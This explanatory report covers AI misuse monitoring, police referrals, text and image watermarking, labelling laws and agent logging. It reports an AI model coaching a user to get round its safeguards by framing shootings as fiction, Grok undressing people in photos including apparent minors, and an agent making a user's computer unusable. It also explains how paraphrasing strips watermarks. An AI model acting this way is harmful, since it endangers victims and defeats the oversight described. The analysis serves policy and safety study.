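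According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts…* (2026), Russian operators of influence campaigns mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. The reports were unusually informative because they described work done outside ChatGPT, but the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success to their boss. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns that the operators mentioned. Those that placed false stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

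The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A count of articles is easier to verify than an operator's claims of success, but it does not show whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

The timing is less clear than in the espionage case. The Russian operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May 2026, so their campaign was under way about five months before OpenAI's announcement. This does not show when OpenAI first noticed the accounts or how long it took to ban them. The superior who received the reports was also not identified.

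Both companies publish such cases regularly. One case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) is a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts opposing the construction of data centres in the United States. Malpedia, an online index of research on cyberattacks, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. These reports help other companies recognise the same groups, but they cannot show how much misuse goes undetected, because they contain only the cases that a company caught and chose to publish.

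### New accounts and other providers

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after the company had disrupted it. Users can also get around country blocks. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, but the operators of the Social Research Center connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. To recognise a returning user, a company has to keep some record of the old account and compare new ones with it. If it links accounts too readily, it will ban innocent people who share a network or a way of writing with a banned user.

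Users can also divide their work among several AI companies. The returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos, while a video company might see only a harmless-looking request. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. Anthropic has called for companies to share more information about threats, which would help with groups that one of them has already identified. Sharing would help less with users who look harmless to every provider or who move to an open-weight model on a private computer.

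### Customers whose conversations are not stored

Nobody can review conversations across accounts after the provider has deleted them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Some business customers have permission to keep their content out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. Automatic checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that they evaluate each interaction separately. They could miss a fraud spread over fifty sessions if each session looked harmless.

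OpenAI makes exceptions to zero retention. When a classifier detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's settings. It can also deny a customer zero retention on particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for the company's most capable models. The requirement applies on every platform that offers these models, even to organisations that previously had zero retention. The company argues that espionage and extortion campaigns can be seen only by looking across many requests.

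Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company worked out with more than 100 of them. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. The company planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications, though real-time classifiers still check that traffic.

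OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. The main difference is that OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide on enforcement, while Anthropic's design leaves the follow-up to the customer. Anthropic's approach should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, since the employer wants to know, but it would be much less useful if the employer were running the fraud.

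### The privacy objection

Routine screening inspects everyone's private conversations and treats every user as a possible suspect. The low base rate makes this objection stronger. In the example above, more than 99.9% of the conversations flagged by the first check were harmless, so staff who reviewed them would mostly be reading innocent people's private messages. Sidhu and colleagues say that monitoring user data requires either informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, but they cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

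The companies reply that nearly all the reading is automated. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under the June policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days, except those that are flagged or that the law requires it to keep. These rules meaningfully limit casual snooping, but they give the least protection to people whom the classifier flags by mistake, because a false flag can both expose a conversation to a reviewer and extend the time that Anthropic keeps it.

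Removing human readers also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have to decide on enforcement without seeing the conversation. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate the alert in its own records and choose what to share, but may have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence.

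The strongest protections are also available only to organisations. A bank, for example, can keep its employees' requests under its own encryption keys. The new storage options do not cover Anthropic's consumer plans, which already stored conversations before the June policy, so an employee who uses a personal account to ask Claude about a rash does not have this option.

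## When a company reports a user to the police

A banned user can still be dangerous, so if a conversation suggests that someone may turn violent, the company can also report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral. In June 2025, OpenAI considered making a referral about an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, but decided against it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

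### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation and banned the account, but O'Leary writes that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required before referring a user to the police.

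Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public. By then she had killed her mother and younger brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI told the police about the first account after the shooting, and about the second upon discovering it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account.

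Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. No court has yet tested their allegations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's complaint, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's answer to the suits. They disagree on these points:

| Subject | Plaintiffs allege | OpenAI replies |
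|---|---|---|
| Decision in June 2025 | Reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but company leaders refused | The account did not meet the threshold for referral |
| ChatGPT's answers | It kept validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content | It turned down over 1,800 of her requests and suggested on over 500 occasions that she seek professional help |
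| Updates in autumn 2025 | They made it easier for her to get violent content | She disliked the new version and said she would use another AI, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% |

The two versions of what happened in June 2025 could both be true, since reviewers may have wanted to report a user's account that did not meet the company's threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff debated calling the police, which fits either version.

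The 1,800 refusals are weaker evidence in OpenAI's favor than they might seem. They suggest that ChatGPT often behaved as intended, but they also mean that one person made an extraordinary number of objectionable requests. If many of these came from the second account, OpenAI had plenty of chances to notice her again. ChatGPT may also have given some very bad answers despite refusing so often. The Canadian Press cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) goes further and states that she relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

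### The old and new thresholds

OpenAI loosened its criteria "several months" before O'Leary's letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers now recognise that a user may be about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, means or timing. O'Leary says that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

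Suppose a user writes that he will take his father's rifle to his old workplace on Friday. Both the old and new criteria should lead to a referral if reviewers believe him. A second user spends weeks describing shootings, mentions having bought a gun and says that people will soon be sorry, but names no place or day. The old criteria would probably have ruled out a referral because he has described no plan, but the new ones allow one if the whole conversation suggests that he may act soon. A novelist who asks for a realistic shooting scene should not meet either set of criteria.

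The new criteria's requirement that the risk of violence still be "imminent" is harder to apply, because the Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. If OpenAI would now refer that account to the police, it must either interpret "imminent" loosely or accept that a user can seem ready to act long before doing so. In either case, it would also refer many people who never attack anyone.

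It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed its criteria early enough to have mattered. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would not say exactly when it changed them. If it did so before February 2026, it could have reviewed accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary's letter does not mention such a review, but in it O'Leary promises better detection of returning users and direct contacts with Canadian police.

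### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

American law doesn't usually require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later did. The court held that because a therapist has a special relationship with the patient, a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

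OpenAI denies that it has a comparable duty. Its motion to dismiss, quoted by Bot Mutiny, distinguishes the company from a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person." There are good reasons for the distinction. A therapist examines a limited number of patients and is professionally trained to judge them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and often knows little about them beyond what they type. And if Van Rootselaar described shootings without identifying a victim, even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn anyone.

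British Columbia's case rests on what OpenAI knew. Its staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police, so the company was not in the position of a bystander. According to the complaint, one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", and by staying silent OpenAI "assumed the risk" of what followed. The province also argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and claimed to protect the public from its known dangers.

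A duty based on actual knowledge would discourage companies from reviewing conversations, since a company that reviewed none would never learn enough to owe anyone a warning, and one that looked carefully could be liable for each wrong decision. Courts could avoid this by also holding companies responsible for what they should have known, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists, but then a company might report every doubtful user to protect itself. Even if the court finds a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a referral would have made a difference. That depends on what the RCMP would have done in the summer of 2025 about someone who had described violence but perhaps no plan.

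The court may never reach these questions. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in early September, before British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the new suits by leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims so that they could be tried in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

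OpenAI made the argument about psychotherapists in a motion filed some weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The motion was still pending then. In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The plaintiffs' complaints, which quote the chats, were due to become public on 8 December, but the parties still had to discuss redactions to the complete logs.

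OpenAI is making a similar argument about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company denies any duty to warn and says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The second point would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account.

Legislators could settle the matter more directly. As of February 2026, Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report threatening behaviour to the police, according to Global News. Eby called for a national standard with a minimum reporting threshold, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government was preparing several bills on AI safety, including an update to the privacy law, but gave no date for that update. In the European Union, the Digital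 Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### The Florida arrest

Anthropic's best-known referral led to an arrest within days. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, describes how sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman at her home after the company reported her conversation with Claude. The public evidence comes from several sources, which are not equally strong:

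- The arrest report is the source for the messages themselves. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes two of them. In the first, at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, the woman allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. In the second, sent about 20 hours later, she allegedly said that she had got a new gun.
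- Investigators also wrote in that report that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that human reviewers then decided to contact the police.
- The sheriff told a local television station that the woman had said she used AI like a "diary".
- Court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September for a written threat, with an arraignment set for 2 November.

Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, so nobody outside the company and the investigation could check the messages in context. Prosecutors took the report seriously enough to charge the woman, but the charge doesn't show whether she had a gun or meant to use one.

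The messages, as quoted, named a target, a weapon and a time, so they could have met even OpenAI's old criteria if reviewers found them credible. But an angry person writing a diary at five in the morning might type the same words without intending to act on them. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

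Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure in more situations than OpenAI's stated criteria do. Anthropic may share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property." The harm need not be imminent. A separate policy on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies involving imminent physical harm or death. Both policies permit disclosure but don't commit Anthropic to it, so readers can't tell from them which conversations its reviewers actually report.

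### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users or fewer. Rijo notes that the company did not break the number down by country or type of threat, compare it with earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to arrests. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

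OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as evidence. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If the 54 days ended with his release, he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral is not one of the 200.

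The case may be a success, since a child could have been in danger, but the man's lawyer denies his guilt. The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission was serious, because the same sentence can mean something quite different in a role-play the chatbot encouraged.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to specific metrics, such as referrals by country.

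### Reporting too little and reporting too much

Suppose a looser threshold led a company to report 1,000 more users to the police, ten of whom were preparing an attack. Stopping even a few of them could save many lives, but the police would also approach 990 people who were not going to hurt anyone. Because attackers are rare among users, the real proportion of attackers among those reported could easily be lower.

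The harm to those 990 people depends mostly on what the police do. A conversation at the door with someone trained in mental health might be unpleasant but sometimes useful, whereas the charge in Florida carries up to 15 years in prison. Police may know about earlier emergency calls or registered guns, so they can sometimes judge a threat better than the company. But they can also overreact, and a company in San Francisco has little control over how officers in another country respond to its report.

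Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that weaker confidentiality would discourage patients from getting treatment and might lead to more violence. The same could happen with chatbots. Someone with frightening thoughts about violence might confide only in ChatGPT, which could persuade them to see a doctor. After reading about the Florida arrest, that person may keep quiet or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can offer help or alert anyone.

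No one knows how often this happens, because company logs don't include conversations that people decided not to have. Van Rootselaar's reported move to another AI is weak evidence that users leave when a service becomes stricter, although she was reacting to its answers rather than to fear of the police. Researchers could ask people directly in surveys and check whether conversations about violent thoughts become less common after a widely reported arrest.

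Companies also have options short of calling the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone, and that it would give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Such measures harm an innocent user much less than a police referral does, but they would probably do little to stop someone who already has a weapon and a plan.

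## Marking, tracing and restricting AI outputs

The companies that reported users to the police could trace a conversation to an account, but people who come across AI-made content elsewhere usually have only the content. Suppose a newspaper editor receives a photograph of a collapsed bridge with a 400-word eyewitness report, and wants to know whether AI produced either. The editor needs evidence of provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it was made. This evidence can come from signed metadata, a watermark, or a detector that estimates from style whether AI made the content.

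### Three ways to trace an output

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An image generator that uses it attaches a record to each file, identifying the tool and including a digital fingerprint of the picture. The generator signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. If somebody alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a forger without the key can't produce a new record that passes. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of the file's origin. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, re-saving a file or converting its format can remove the record, so a missing signature means very little.

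A watermark is a signal in the content itself that people do not notice but a detector can find. In a picture it is a set of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text it is a pattern of word choices, so it survives copying and pasting. Google calls its watermarks SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google's researchers tested detection on 10,000 images after 30 common alterations, with the false alarm rate set at 0.1%. OpenAI's image checker looks for both C2PA records and SynthID marks. When it finds neither, the checker draws no definite conclusion, according to techyes (2026).

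Style detectors look for statistical signs of machine writing in unmarked text. They work without the developer's help, so they are the only option for an open-weight model whose user has switched off marking. They are also the least reliable option. OpenAI withdrew its style detector in 2023 because of low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Users can evade style detectors by asking a model to change its style. The detectors also wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Watermark detectors don't have this last problem, since each looks for one company's key.

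### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known text watermark in 2023. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. As *WaterJudge* (2024) explains, the software applies a hash function to the previous token, which gives a result that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses this result to label a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red, then adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. The model then chooses a token as usual. If the calculation includes a secret key, outsiders cannot work out which tokens are green.

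A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green word over a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "dull" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The bonus has almost no effect when only one word fits. Android Authority's *How Claude watermarks text* repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which "Mathematica" must follow "Principia". If the right word is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the bonus raises the chance of a green alternative from 0.1% to 0.7%.

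To check a text, the detector recalculates the colours and counts the green words. If g of T words are green,

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Unmarked text should contain about γT green words, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical chance variation in the count. So z is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. With γ = 0.5, a 200-word text should have about 100 green words, give or take 7. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, and only about one unmarked text in 70,000 would score that high. A 20-word post with the same share of green words (13) has a z of about 1.3. About one unmarked post in eight would score at least that high, so the test is nearly useless for short messages.

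*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the formula for predicting the z-score test's false alarms treats each word as a separate coin toss. But the same pair of words always gets the same colour, so an article that repeats "city council" forty times counts one toss forty times. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts.

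Google has used a different method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. The model draws several candidates for the next word from its normal probabilities, so a very likely word can be drawn more than once. A secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking value for each candidate. A knockout tournament then selects the word the model writes, with the higher value winning each match. If all the candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect on the choice. The detector averages these values across the text, and a high average suggests a watermark. In the version that vendors report using, the watermark doesn't change how likely each answer is, but it does make repeated answers to the same question more alike.

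### Tests of SynthID

Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings, according to *Watermarking* (2026). This is good evidence about quality, but it does not show how often the detector is wrong. Outsiders can't easily measure this, because no company has released matching watermarked and unwatermarked outputs. Independent tests use the open-source version of SynthID-Text, and the deployed systems could perform better or worse.

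Nemecek and colleagues ran that version on two open-weight models. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56 to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On computer code it did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The detector used a simple average, and a trained detector that comes with the software might have caught more.

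These results also bear on the most prominent complaint about watermarks, that they make code worse. With the watermark, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 3.1 percentage points on one model and did not fall on the other. For prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did.

Another test of an open-source setup, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), found a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The detector recognised only 20% of watermarked texts and labelled the rest "uncertain". Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 recognised texts.

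Light editing harms detection much less. In *ByteMark* (2026), the AUROC for SynthID stayed above 0.95 after researchers randomly deleted about 15% of the words or inserted the same proportion of random tokens. This looks inconsistent with Nemecek and colleagues, who got only 0.78 and 0.82 on unedited prose. The difference may be partly because the ByteMark models continued passages of web text, which probably leaves more freedom in word choice than answering a question does. *ByteMark* also cautions that a high AUROC after editing does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for clean text.

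Paraphrasing by another model defeats all of these schemes quite easily. *VOW* (2026) found that none of the watermarks it compared remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Watermarks can therefore identify text from people who make little effort to hide its origin, such as a student who pastes in an essay unchanged, but they are a poor defence against a propaganda team that uses a second chatbot to reword its text.

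### Claude's watermark and its critics

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, using an approach based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not switch this off. It has since extended the watermark to many older models. The watermark may be unreliable on six of those models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

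The detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, so the newspaper editor could apply to use it. A positive result would mean that Claude had probably processed the account, but the witness might have written it in Portuguese and asked Claude to translate it. If Claude only proofread it, the watermark would be confined to the corrections and might be too faint to detect.

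Many users disliked the announcement. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of people cancelling subscriptions, and a tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic denies that anyone can trace it to a person, organisation or conversation, and the published SynthID method includes no information about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matched. The text would look the same to outsiders, so only an audit of the keys could show whether a company was doing this, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

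The company whose model generates the text also runs the detector and chooses its threshold. Someone wrongly flagged as having used Claude can challenge the result only through Anthropic's tools. This is too little protection for a student facing expulsion, and Nemecek and colleagues reasonably call for published error rates and an independent way to dispute a finding.

### Labelling laws in the EU, California and China

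Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency obligations between providers and deployers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). If an advertising agency fakes a video of a mayor taking a bribe, the video generator's provider must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and the agency must tell viewers that the video is fake. An AI-written article about the council's budget also needs a label, unless someone legally responsible for publishing it has genuinely reviewed it and documented the review. This exception, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*, covers much ordinary newspaper work.

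| Place | Who must act | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; mark generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026; for marking by generative systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| EU | Deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
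| California | Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio; offer a visible label and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Show users any provenance data attached to content | 1 January 2027 |
| China | AI services | Add visible or audible labels where content could mislead, and hidden labels in the metadata | 1 September 2025 |
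| China | Online platforms | Check uploads for hidden labels and tell users what they find | 1 September 2025 |

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, so Claude's text watermark has more to do with EU rules than with California's. China's rules put more of the burden on platforms, which must also label content as suspected AI output if it has no declaration but shows signs of being AI-generated. A Chinese service can give a user content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must then keep records of who received the content for at least six months.

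In the EU, breaking the marking rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. The rules apply to AI systems, so a firm that builds an app on someone else's model must also comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps for complying, and its final version was published on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

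The code commits signatories to provide detection, but each company uses its own watermark and keys. An editor who does not know which model wrote a text would have to try one detector after another. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, a human text has about an 18% chance of being flagged by at least one. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a further duty to make watermark detection work across providers applies from 2 February 2027. This should make checking easier, but false alarms will still add up across detectors unless the combined system also has a limit on them.

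It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the rule for code. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to switch off its watermark where word choice is limited, and no company discloses whether it does. *Watermarking* proposes audits with separate limits on how often human text is attributed to AI and how often AI text goes unrecognised. Regulators could then at least check error rates against those limits.

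### What Deezer does with AI-made music

The French streaming service Deezer can recognise AI-generated music, which lets it measure how much is uploaded. In June 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all uploads, and the number had been rising steadily, according to Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*.

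Deezer allows AI tracks but has labelled them since June 2025 and keeps them out of its recommendations. It also withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, which typically come from bots that play a track repeatedly to earn money for its uploader. Deezer flagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and judged up to 85% of their streams fraudulent (Deezer, 2026). These figures leave out any AI tracks that Deezer's detector fails to recognise.

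Deezer can tolerate some mistakes because a wrong label does limited damage and the company can correct it. A musician whose song disappears from recommendations might still lose income, so even this mild policy should include an appeals process.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Labels don't prevent the harm done by content that should never have been made. A watermark may prove that a nude picture of a schoolgirl is fake, but her classmates can still share it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove clothing from people in photographs, and it often did.

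Outsiders noticed quickly because Grok posted many of the pictures publicly on X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Google model estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is rough. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, also reported that Grok had produced sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

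*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure by extrapolating from a sample. It is not a count of images that a court or the police have found illegal. The scale would be appalling even if the estimate were several times too high.

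Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK's data protection regulator also began an investigation. The European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

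The company's changes did not fully work. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on the service. Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October.

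Neither main case had produced a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site in the UK.

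Both investigations face the question of whether Grok counts as part of X. The British law covers content that users share on X, but Ofcom says it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The same image can therefore fall inside or outside its case depending on where someone made it. In the EU, X has filed three annual risk reports. None mentions Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. If a platform can leave out its own chatbot, these reports are of little use for overseeing AI outputs.

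The EU has since added a direct ban, effective 2 December 2026, on selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer a system, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

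A classifier can recognise a request to undress someone, but it can't determine from a photograph whether the person agreed. Refusing all such requests about real people is probably the safest course for a general chatbot, though it would also turn away the few users who have consent. Vergnolle doubts that a new law was the best answer when regulators had not finished enforcing the old one. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU.

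## Recording what AI agents do

An order that an AI agent placed or a form that it filled in usually looks just like one from a person, whereas a picture can carry a watermark. For example, a dental clinic might want 40 boxes of gloves and receive 400. If the manager's chat with the clinic's agent contains only a request to reorder gloves as usual and a reply confirming the order, the manager can't tell from it why 360 extra boxes arrived.

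Agents work in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, acting through a tool and observing the result. One request can set off hundreds of rounds, while the user sees only the last message. Many of the effects appear on other people's systems, such as a wholesaler's order book or a police website. The agent may also hand part of the work to another company's agent, whose steps are missing from the first company's records.

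The chat may reveal little about why an agent caused damage, even when the damage is to the user's own computer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until it was unusable. To find out why, an investigator would need the agent's commands and the computer's responses, in order.

### Activity logs and the records around them

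Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. An activity log records all the agent's inputs and outputs, with times, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. The log should also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that assembles its prompts and passes its commands to tools.

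Here is an invented entry for the glove order. The clinic's agent had sent its request to an agent run by a purchasing broker, and this is the step at which the broker's agent bought the gloves:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
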